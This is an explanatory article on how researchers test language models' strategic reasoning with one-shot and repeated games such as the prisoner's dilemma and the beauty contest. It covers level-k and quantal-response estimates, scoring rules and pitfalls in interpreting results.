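# One-Shot and Repeated Games as Tests of Strategic Reasoning in Language Models

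## One-shot games, repeated games and how models are made to play them

Game theory studies decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others decide. For decades, economists and psychologists have had volunteers play small games with fixed payoffs to see how people reason about one another. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These games are convenient tests because the researcher sets the payoffs, and so can calculate what a fully rational player would do and compare the model's choice with that. Some tests ask for a single choice, while others have the model play the same game many times against the same opponent, with a record of earlier rounds.

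### The prisoner's dilemma

A game in this sense consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models a version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. In each cell below, your own payoff comes first.

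| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is the best response to either action, which makes it a dominant strategy. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of games like this one, defines the condition formally: action $a$ strictly dominates action $a'$ for player $i$ if $u_i(a, a_{-i}) > u_i(a', a_{-i})$ for every $a_{-i}$, where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-i}$ is the other players' actions.

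A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Here it is mutual defection, because a player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 point to 0. The dilemma is that both players get 1 point when they could each have got 3 by cooperating.

Most games have no dominant strategy, so analysing them depends more on the idea of equilibrium. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, uses one such game, the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple must choose between football and ballet. If both pick football, one partner gets 10 points and the other 7; if both pick ballet, the payoffs are reversed; if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Both matching choices are Nash equilibria, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other, so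 a player who fails to match their partner may still have reasoned correctly.

The payoffs differ from study to study. Akata and colleagues used 10, 8, 5 and 0 points in their prisoner's dilemma, while Tewolde and colleagues used 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defection is dominant in all three versions, but the incentive to defect varies in strength. Against a defector, defecting earns 5 points more than cooperating in Akata and colleagues' version, but only 1 point more in the other two. Cooperation rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the game has the same name.

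### One game, two prompts

To put a game to a language model, the researcher turns the payoff table into sentences and adds a question. The actions usually get neutral labels, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" do not sway the answer. With J for cooperation and F for defection, a one-shot prompt might read:

> Two players each pick J or F without seeing the other's pick. If both pick J, each earns 3 points. If both pick F, each earns 1 point. If the picks differ, the player who picked F earns 5 points and the player who picked J earns 0. There is only one round. What do you pick?

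In a one-shot game, the model has no past to look at and no future to influence, so the dominance argument applies in full. Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent models on one-shot versions of four social dilemmas (games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good), and the models defected throughout, whether large or small and with or without extended reasoning. By contrast, Affonso cites a meta-analysis that puts human cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas at about 37 per cent. Cooperating in such a test is not necessarily a mistake in reasoning, since a player may care about something other than the points. Other one-shot games better show how many steps of "what will they think I think" a player works through, which researchers often score with a scheme called level-k.

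The repeated version keeps the rules and adds a record. Affonso's example stands at round 7 of 10, and in the same wording it would look like this:

> [Rules as before.] The match lasts 10 rounds against the same opponent. In rounds 1 to 4, you both picked J. In rounds 5 and 6, you picked J and your opponent picked F. It is now round 7. What do you pick?

The payoffs are the same, but the game is now repeated. The opponent cooperated four times and then defected twice, and it can respond to the model's choice in the three rounds that remain after this one. A sensible player might retaliate, try to restore cooperation, or conclude that the opponent will not cooperate again. Affonso prints answers from three models to this prompt. GPT-5 Nano defected, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated. (All three developers have released stronger models since.) The answer from Opus 4.6 is not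 typical of that model, which cooperated after an opponent's defection only 4.5 per cent of the time over the whole dataset.

A human player remembers the earlier rounds of a repeated game, but a language model can use only what its input contains about them. Playing does not change the model's internal parameters, and each request normally starts without any record of previous ones. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer's guide to sending requests to Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the user sends the whole conversation again each time. A newer feature, still in beta, can keep the conversation on Anthropic's servers, but this changes only where the text is stored.

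A repeated game with a language model is thus a loop run by an ordinary program. Akata and colleagues wrote out the payoffs as rules, then combined the rules, the history so far and the question into one prompt. After each round, they added both players' choices and scores to the history before sending the next prompt, so ten rounds meant ten separate requests to each model. The experimenter has complete control over the model's memory, unlike a human subject's. A researcher can shorten the history or leave it out, and can also make one up because, according to the guide, users may themselves write the earlier replies attributed to Claude.

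### Rounds and runs

In this literature, "repeated" can refer to rounds or to runs. A round is one play of the game within a longer match, and players can base their choices on earlier rounds. A run is one complete execution of the test, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses both. Models play an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which they see all earlier rounds, and each pair plays the whole match 20 times with different random seeds. Other authors call a run a trial, a match or an episode.

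Researchers need several runs because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Adding rounds to a single run is no substitute, because later rounds can depend on earlier ones. In one match run by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4, a 2023 model, played an opponent programmed to defect in the first round and cooperate in the next nine. GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. Its 90 per cent defection rate is weaker evidence than ten independent observations would provide, because all nine defections followed from a single event. If GPT-4 had happened to ignore the opponent's defection, it might have cooperated in most of the later rounds.

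Affonso's dataset contains 578,425 rounds but only 51,906 runs, or about eleven rounds per run. The nine strongest models played only one run for each combination of game and opponent.

Some tests have many rounds and no history. The model answers the same question ten times, perhaps with a note that this is round 4 or round 9, but never learns what happened before. If the opponent is equally in the dark, this amounts to ten one-shot games. A player's total is the sum

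$$u(a_1,b_1)+u(a_2,b_2)+\dots+u(a_{10},b_{10}),$$

where $a_t$ is the player's own choice in round $t$ and $b_t$ the opponent's. As long as no $b_t$ depends on an earlier $a$, the player maximises the sum by maximising each term separately, and in the prisoner's dilemma that means defecting every time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the general result for what theorists call the stage game, the single game that is played in each round. If all players use strategies that ignore the past, the only equilibria left are those in which every round is itself an equilibrium of the stage game.

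A game can be repeated even if the model sees no history, because the opponent may respond to the model's earlier moves. Suppose the opponent is tit-for-tat, a simple program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. Each time the model defects, tit-for-tat defects in the next round, which lowers the model's score, but the model has no way to find out why. A researcher who scores the rounds as a series of one-shot games will misinterpret the results.

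In *GTBENCH*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one in which models saw past rounds and another in which they played each round individually. The joint payoff rose over the rounds only when models saw the history, and the researchers concluded that models can use the past to adjust their strategies. That inference is reasonable, but the prompt introduced the history by telling the model that it had been in this situation with its partner before, which could also have led it to expect to meet the partner again.

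### The parts of a test

In any test of this kind, the researcher chooses the game, the horizon, the history, the opponent, the number of runs and the scoring rule. Two studies can use the same game but differ in all the other choices.

A game's horizon is the number of rounds and what the players know about that number. Akata and colleagues told the models at the start that there would be ten rounds, as did Affonso. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one, for an average of 100 rounds. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every match had 15 rounds, but the players never learned the number. The first version of that paper judged the models against the prediction for players who know which round is the last and can reason backwards from it. This comparison was later withdrawn because the prediction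 was for a different game from the one the models had played.

Affonso showed the model all earlier rounds, while *The Memory Curse* shows only the most recent ones. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) also uses a window of recent rounds, but adds running totals of each player's choices and points. The opponent can be another model, a copy of the same one (self-play), a fixed program such as tit-for-tat, or a person. Results are easier to interpret with a fixed program, because the researcher knows how it would have answered any move, whereas when two models play each other, either one may have caused the outcome.

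The choice of scoring rule can reverse the verdict on a model's play. In the six rounds in the prompt above, the model cooperates 100 per cent of the time and has 12 points to its opponent's 22. Akata and colleagues divided a player's score by the most it could have earned, here 30 points, which gives a middling 0.40. Duan and colleagues divided the difference between the two players' scores by their sum, which gives −0.29, a clear loss. They also computed regret, the points a player missed by not choosing the best response in each round, which here is 10. Round-by-round regret has a further weakness in a repeated game because it is calculated as if the opponent's moves were fixed, when an early defection might well have cut short the four rounds of mutual cooperation.

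Duan and colleagues found that CodeLlama-34b, a small open model trained largely on program code, scored better than GPT-4 on regret in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. When they read through the matches, they saw that GPT-4 cooperated more often, which is how the two players reach the highest joint payoff.

GTBench is a good example of the early batteries. It had ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim, a three-card poker and a sealed-bid auction, and each pairing played 50 valid matches. In most of the games, a model made several moves but did not play the same game again knowing how the last one had ended. The exception was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which is classified as dynamic in the main text but as static in the appendix, because both players move at once. "Static" can also mean that there is only one choice to make, so "one-shot" is the safer term for that meaning.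 The models tested dated from 2023 and early 2024. They lost practically every match to a standard search program in the board games and Nim, but that result applies only to models of that period.

Newer tests pay more attention to how a model uses the outcome of a round. In *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told twelve models after each round whether they had won, let them revise their plans, and scored the first-round win rate and the trend over five rounds. In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the model receives a list of earlier choices with its own payoff from each and must name its next action.

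## What a single choice shows about depth of reasoning

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best choice whatever the other player does, so a model can choose it without thinking about the other player. To test how far a player reasons about other people's reasoning, researchers need a game in which the best choice depends on how the others reason. The standard one is the p-beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to p times the average wins, where p is usually two-thirds. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers won by picking the faces that most other readers would pick.

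### The levels of the beauty contest

The level-k model sorts players by the number of reasoning steps they take. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player goes on to 14.8. In general, a level-k player picks

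$$l_k = 50\,p^k,$$

which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. If all players picked the same number above 0, the target would lie below it, and any of them could win outright by going a little lower.

A player can also reach 0 by elimination. The target can never be above 66.7, so higher numbers are not worth picking. If nobody picks them, the target cannot be above 44.4, and so on. When players choose whole numbers, only 0 remains after 11 such steps (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*).

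People rarely reason all the way to 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, students averaged 36.7 with p at two-thirds, which is close to level 1, and none chose 0. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 16 versions of the game, taken from Nagel's study and four other human studies. Each model answered each version 50 times, each time in a fresh request. For Nagel's two-thirds game, the prompt described the model as one of 18 players and its opponents as undergraduates.

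In the paper's first version, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 9.8 in this game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.8, GPT-4o mini 18.0 and GPT-4o 21.2. The small Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.7, about the same as the students. In the revised version, the averages range from 2.8 to 22.2, and Llama's guesses are among the lowest instead of the highest. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025), a study by other researchers, found much less depth. It places its model players between levels 0 and 1, below human subjects.

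A model's average answer is a poor guide to its level of reasoning. If a model answers 0 half the time and 50 the other half, its average is 25, close to the level-2 guess, though none of its answers is near level 2. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) reports medians because some models answered 0 in some trials and well above 0 in others.

### Estimating levels from a set of guesses

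A better method uses the whole distribution of guesses. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked six models to play an 11-player contest 100 times each, with every request independent of the others. They treated each answer as the guess of some level plus random error, and looked for the mix of levels that best explained the answers. If $\pi_k$ is the share of answers from level k, and $f_k(g)$ is the probability that a level-k player guesses $g$, the method chooses the shares that maximise

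$$\sum_i \log\Big(\sum_k \pi_k\, f_k(g_i)\Big),$$

where $g_i$ is the i-th guess. A cluster of answers around 22 puts most of the weight on level 2. A guess of 28 lies between levels 1 and 2, so its label depends on how much error the method allows.

The labels also depend on the assumption that level 0 averages 50. A player who expects the others to average 60, and therefore picks 40, has taken one step of reasoning, but under this method a choice of 40 falls between level 0 and level 1.

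Kader and Lee also fitted the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one just below. The mixture follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ (tau), which summarises depth in one number. With τ at 1.5, a player at step 2 expects 40 per cent of the others to be at step 0 and 60 per cent at step 1. This player expects their average to be 40 and so picks 26.7, while a level-2 player would pick 22.2.

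Both methods look at choices and ignore winnings, because a player who reasons better can still earn less. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a symmetric game in which one player chooses at random and the other predicts this perfectly and responds as well as possible. The random player earns 3 on average and the other earns 0.5, because the best response happens to give the random player more.

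Kader and Lee used two further games. In the guessing game, each of two players has a range of allowed numbers and a multiplier, and earns more the closer their number is to their multiplier times the other player's number. If the first player has a range of 100 to 900 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the second has a range of 100 to 500 and a multiplier of 1.5, then the first player picks 500, 150, 250, 112.5, 187.5 and 100 at levels 0 to 5. A lower number therefore does not always mean more steps of reasoning. In the money request game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, with a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Asking for 20 is the safe choice and counts as level 0, 19 is level 1, 18 is level 2, and so on.

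Here are the estimates of τ. The human figures come from earlier experiments, with different people in each game.

| | Beauty contest, p = 2/3 | Beauty contest, p = 1/2 | Beauty contest, p = 4/3 | Guessing game | Money request game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
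| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, think more deeply about strategy than standard models. The first and fourth columns mostly support this, although all six models now have much stronger successors. But if τ measured a general ability, it should be fairly stable from game to game, and it is not. OpenAI's o1-preview scores far above people in the ordinary beauty contest and far below them in the money request game. GPT-4's τ falls by three-quarters when the fraction changes from two-thirds to a half, which alters only the arithmetic. Some estimates are also very imprecise. The 95 per cent interval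 for Claude 4 Sonnet in the first column runs from 0.00 to 4.23.

### Quantal response and the scale of the payoffs

Players make mistakes, so a theory of levels needs a model of error. Liu and colleagues give each level above 0 an error rate. The player picks a best response most of the time and otherwise picks any other action at random. This rule is simple, but it makes a severe mistake as likely as a trivial one.

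Under logit quantal response, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If $U_j$ is the expected payoff of action $j$, the player chooses it with probability

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_a e^{\lambda U_a}},$$

where the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter λ (lambda) measures precision, that is, how strongly differences in payoff steer the choice. At λ = 0, the player ignores the payoffs and every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the player settles on the action with the highest expected payoff.

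This parameter has units. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player who expects the opponent to toss a coin. Defecting then earns 3 points on average and cooperating earns 1.5. With λ = 1, the probability of defection is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}}\approx 0.82.$$

Multiplying every payoff by ten, as an experimenter would by counting in ten-cent coins instead of euros, raises the difference between the two actions from 1.5 to 15. With λ still at 1, the formula then predicts defection almost every time. If the player still defects 82 per cent of the time, the estimate of λ has to drop to 0.1, which makes the player seem ten times less precise even though the behaviour is the same. Only the product of λ and the payoffs affects the choice, so a λ of 0.5 in one study can't be compared with a λ of 2 in another unless the payoffs are on the same scale. Adding a constant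 to every payoff changes neither the predicted choices nor the estimate of λ.

### Twenty-two models on thirteen games

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, combined quantal response with levels of reasoning and applied the combination to 22 models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model played 13 one-shot games, with 30 independent trials per game. The games were abstract payoff tables and included pure competition, coordination, social dilemmas, games with a first and a second mover, and games with hidden information.

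Their model, truncated quantal response, gives each player a level k from a Poisson distribution with mean τ. A level-k player forms a belief about the others from the strategies of the lower levels, works out the expected payoff of each action, and chooses by the logit formula with

$$\lambda_k=\gamma k.$$

Level-0 players therefore choose at random, and players at higher levels think further ahead and make fewer mistakes. Jia and colleagues then searched for the τ and γ (gamma) that made the 30 observed choices most likely. They note that γ can depend on the payoff scale and use τ as their measure of depth. This is sensible because multiplying all the payoffs by ten divides γ by ten and leaves τ unchanged.

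o3-mini had the highest τ, alone or tied, in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. Again, the same model could appear to reason deeply in one game and shallowly in another. o1 scored 4.74 in the baseline competitive game but 0.14 in the baseline social dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 in the first and 2.72 in the second. Jia and colleagues also read the three leading models' reasoning without knowing which model had written it. They concluded that results depended on each model's habitual style, such as choosing the action with the least bad worst case, and that longer reasoning did not reliably lead to better decisions.

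τ probably does not measure depth in all of these games. The payoff table that Jia and colleagues print for their social dilemmas is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Defection is dominant, so a level-1 player and a level-5 player both prefer to defect, and the choice does not distinguish them. The fit therefore has to estimate both τ and γ from a single number, the share of trials in which the model defected. A share of 90 per cent fits a τ of 1.6 with perfect precision and a τ of 4 with some noise equally well.

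The formula cannot fit steady cooperation, because it predicts defection at least half the time for any value of τ. For a model that cooperated in all 30 trials, the formula's closest prediction is a 50% chance of cooperation. The score of 0.14 for o1 could therefore come from random play or from a consistent preference for cooperation.

High scores raise similar doubts. Four models, including o1, have a τ of exactly 4.225 in both versions of a coordination game with hidden payoffs. Each probably gave the same answer in all 30 trials, and if so, the data cannot distinguish deep reasoning from very deep reasoning. In the example tables for that game, the first action has a higher payoff than the second whatever the opponent does and whichever table applies, so a model can choose correctly without considering its opponent.

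### What a low guess can mean

The beauty contest avoids this problem, since with more than two players the best guess always depends on the others. But a low guess is not necessarily a good one. If the other 17 players in a group of 18 average 37, as Nagel's students did, the best guess is about 24.2, slightly below two-thirds of 37 because the player's own number lowers the average. A player who picks 0 in that group moves the target to 23.3 and loses to anyone who picked a number from 1 to 46. By this measure, GPT-4o's average of 21.2 against undergraduates was a better guess than Gemini's 9.8, although the lower number counts as deeper reasoning.

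One of GPT-4o's answers to Alekseenko and colleagues shows how a level-k label can misstate depth of reasoning. The prompt described the opponent as a first-year student. GPT-4o explained that repeated reasoning leads to 0, added that students without training in game theory would not go that far, and chose 22. A level-k analysis classifies that answer as level 2, even though GPT-4o had worked out the equilibrium in its written explanation and deliberately chose a higher number.

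A guess of 0 is just as ambiguous. The player may have worked through every step and expect the others to do so too, or it may have a mistaken view of its opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-person contest, once against other students and once against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 2. The students averaged 29 against people and 23 against the models, mostly because more of them chose 0 against the models. They cited the models' reasoning ability or willingness to cooperate. Both models had in fact picked 50, but the students who chose 0 still won, because in a group that small any number below 50 beats two players on 50.

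A third possibility is recall. Textbooks on behavioural game theory commonly include the beauty contest, usually with 0 as the solution, and a model may simply repeat that answer. In Kim's study, the small GPT-4.1 nano had a median guess of 0 against every kind of opponent. With only one kind of opponent, that guess would have been scored as the deepest reasoning possible. Kader and Lee's results for p = 4/3 also suggest recall. In this version, the same reasoning leads upwards from 50 to 66.7 and 88.9, and eventually to an equilibrium of 100, but τ fell to zero for every model except o1-preview. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. That is plausible but far from certain, since human players also do badly in this version, with a τ of 0.36.

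### Separating ability from belief

The simplest way to resolve part of this ambiguity within the one-shot format is to change only the opponent. Kim gave 28 models the two-thirds game with three descriptions of the other players: humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model played 50 trials with each description. In 21 of the 28 models, guesses were clearly lower against AI than against humans, and across these 21 the typical median was 20 against humans and 0 against AI. A model that guesses this way can evidently work out the equilibrium, and guesses higher against humans because it predicts that they will stop short of it. Twenty is a sensible guess against humans, since it is the right answer if they average 30.

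Several of the other seven models gave a fixed answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's median guess was 22 in all three conditions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 50. Kim interprets the differences between conditions as a sign of self-awareness, partly because average guesses fell a little further when the opponents were "like you". But the guesses show only that a model expects different opponents to play differently. Cuhel, Za and Panos give a more modest explanation of such effects in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. In their experiments, seven frontier models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves.

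Alekseenko and colleagues varied the opponents too, and all five models' guesses moved in the expected direction in each of the revised paper's six comparisons. In the first version, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guesses averaged 22.8 against economics freshmen and 7.4 against an audience at a game theory conference. But the prompt also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so changing the opponents also changed the role the model was given. In one answer, Claude described itself as someone with a low score on a test of reflective thinking, wrote that it did not want to overthink the matter, and picked 35. That guess may reflect the assigned role more than any beliefs about the other players.

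Experiments like Kim's are feasible because one-shot tests need few requests and their trials are independent. The whole study took 4,200 requests. A ten-round match between two models takes 20, so the same number of requests would have covered 210 matches, each of them a single run. An odd answer in one trial cannot affect the next, whereas an early defection in a repeated match can affect later rounds. And when two prompts differ in one phrase, any difference in the guesses beyond sampling noise must come from that phrase. However, a single choice cannot show whether a player would correct a bad guess after seeing the result. Testing that requires several rounds.

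The results also depend heavily on when and how researchers tested the models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most studies of strategic behaviour gave models a scripted prompt but no tools or added reasoning procedures. The models' low scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, which usually have both.

In the two-player beauty contest, a player doesn't need to predict the opponent's guess. With numbers $a$ and $b$, the target is $(a+b)/3$, which is always below the midpoint $(a+b)/2$ and therefore closer to the smaller number. The lower guess wins, so 0 never loses. GPT-4o's answer of 22 came from this version of the game, so its argument about untrained students was irrelevant. Alekseenko and colleagues collected 500 answers to two-player versions and had GPT-4o sort the explanations. None of the explanations included the point that 0 is safe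 against any opponent. By contrast, Kader and Lee found that o1-preview played the two-player game almost exactly as a fully rational player would, with a τ of 7.09.

Barak and Costa-Gomes used the two-player game as one of three checks on their students, and only one student in six passed all three. They also asked the students to predict the other participants' numbers by spreading 17 tokens over 20 intervals, then tested whether each student's choice was a best response to that prediction. Finally, they showed the students a set of numbers that the other players had supposedly chosen and asked for the best response.

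Researchers can put the same questions to a model, and Kader and Lee asked the last of them. In the ordinary beauty contest, all six models gave a best response when the prompt stated the other players' numbers. Gemini 1.5 Flash's weak guesses in that game therefore cannot come from a failure to work out two-thirds of an average. More likely, it predicted the other players' numbers poorly. In the guessing game, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got the same kind of question wrong almost every time, so the table has no depth estimate for either.

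## What changes when the game is played again

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the payoff table alone determines the best choice. When the same two players meet repeatedly, the best choice also depends on how many rounds are left, whether the players know that number, and how the opponent reacts to earlier moves.

### A known last round

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Theorists solve this game by backward induction, starting from the last round. No rounds follow round 10, so it is a one-shot dilemma and both players defect. A player might cooperate in round 9 to encourage cooperation in round 10, but both will defect in round 10 regardless, so both defect in round 9 too. The same argument applies to round 8 and every earlier round.

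In symbols, if every later round will end in mutual defection, a player in round $t$ can still expect a total of

$$u(a_t,b_t)+(10-t)\cdot 1,$$

where $a_t$ is the player's own choice and $b_t$ the opponent's. The second term is one point for each round to come. It does not contain $a_t$, so the player can only improve the first term, and defection does that against either move. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains the same proof for the donation game, in which one player decides whether to pay a cost so that another receives a benefit. With a known last round, never giving is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards.

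The argument requires each player to expect the other to follow it. Tit-for-tat involves no such reasoning. Against it, constant defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32. A player who thinks the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat can therefore have good reason to cooperate early on, as David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982. Defection is the better choice against every possible opponent only in round 10. Even then, people cooperate about 10 to 20 per cent of the time, according to the human studies that Affonso cites.

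### An uncertain end

Backward induction has to start from a known last round. Suppose instead that after every round the game continues with probability $\delta$ (delta), so the players never know which round is the last. The payoffs are T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Suppose also that the opponent plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the other side defects once and then defects for good.

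A player who always cooperates with this opponent can expect

$$R+\delta R+\delta^2R+\dots=\frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects now gets T once, and then at best P in every later round:

$$T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperation pays at least as well if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

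With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, which corresponds to an average game length of two rounds. With a 0.75 chance of another round, cooperating is worth 12 points and defecting 8. With a 0.25 chance, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3.

The threshold depends on the payoffs and the opponent's strategy. It is also 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, but 0.4 for the version that Akata and colleagues used. Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available, so 0.5 is the lowest continuation chance at which any strategy can keep both players cooperating throughout. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the other player does, so a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating. The continuation chance must be at least two-thirds to make that unprofitable.

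Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible without making it the correct answer. If both players always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone, however likely the game is to continue. Folk theorems show that repeated games can have many equilibria. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues prove, players can sustain any combination of actions that gives every player a higher payoff than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, if the chance of continuing is high enough.

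A single move in a repeated game can't be scored on its own. A defection in round 4 may be a punishment that keeps an opponent cooperating or an attempt to exploit a trusting one, and the researcher can tell which only by looking at the surrounding rounds. Which prediction applies also depends on the choice of horizon, as the comparison withdrawn from *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* illustrates.

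### The first round of many

The first round of a repeated game has no history, like a one-shot game, but the opponent will see the move and can respond to it. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four social dilemmas in both one-shot and repeated form. In the repeated form, the game continued with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and the prompt showed the last three rounds. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 stood for everyone defecting and 1 for everyone cooperating. The average rescaled payoff was 0.07 in the one-shot games and 0.59 in the repeated ones. Each combination of players had only three runs, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one combination.

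These averages cover whole matches, and in some games the models cooperated less in the first round. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected immediately in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, although another round was likely. Tewolde and colleagues also tested continuation chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and found little difference. This is weak evidence about whether the models understand the horizon, since all three values are above the threshold and a rational player would have no need to change strategy.

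In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) also compared first and later rounds, but they measured how well models predict people's choices instead of having the models play. They used 120 pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned model from the same developer, trained further to give answers that people approve of. For every human decision, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option and then correlated these probabilities with the actual choices. The table counts the pairs in which each kind of model predicted better, excluding pairs with unusable predictions.

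| Human choices in | Aligned model better | Base model better |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot games with two options each | 57 | 14 |
| Bargaining, round 1 | 61 | 32 |
| Negotiation, round 1 | 39 | 33 |
| Persuasion, round 1 | 30 | 23 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 4 | 82 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 1 | 56 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 8 | 31 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, all rounds | 13 | 81 |

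Across all the repeated games, base models won 213 comparisons and aligned models won 22. Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to the aligned models' bias towards textbook behaviour. In the one-shot games, human choices were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium (a correlation of 0.62), and the aligned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models'. In later rounds of repeated games, people retaliate, forgive and hold grudges, and aligned models predict too little of this.

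The evidence is much stronger for later rounds than for round 1, where the aligned models' lead in negotiation and persuasion is small enough to be chance. The one-shot data also come from different games and different people. Still, the round 1 results in bargaining games resemble those for one-shot games even though more rounds may follow, which is surprising if one expects the prospect of future rounds to matter most. The results reverse only once there are earlier rounds to react to. Anyone choosing a model to stand in for human subjects could therefore pick the wrong one by testing models on single choices.

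### Longer and shorter futures

Testing whether a model uses the horizon requires continuation chances on both sides of the threshold. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used such chances with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They ran seven tournaments in which small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another and against programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Matches had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, giving continuation chances of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. In the prompt, they gave the model the chance of ending, told it to maximise its total score and asked it for a written reason before each move.

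Most tournaments had 24 players. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85.2 per cent of its moves when the chance of a match ending after each round was 10 per cent, 76.8 per cent when it was 25 per cent, and 2.2 per cent when it was 75 per cent. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rates in the same three conditions were 87.6, 87.1 and 95.7 per cent. In the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

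The threshold predicts Gemini's collapse. Its opponents probably do not explain it, because when a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the opponent has done anything. The evidence on GPT-4o mini is thinner, because it made only 194 decisions before it was eliminated and each tournament ran once. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

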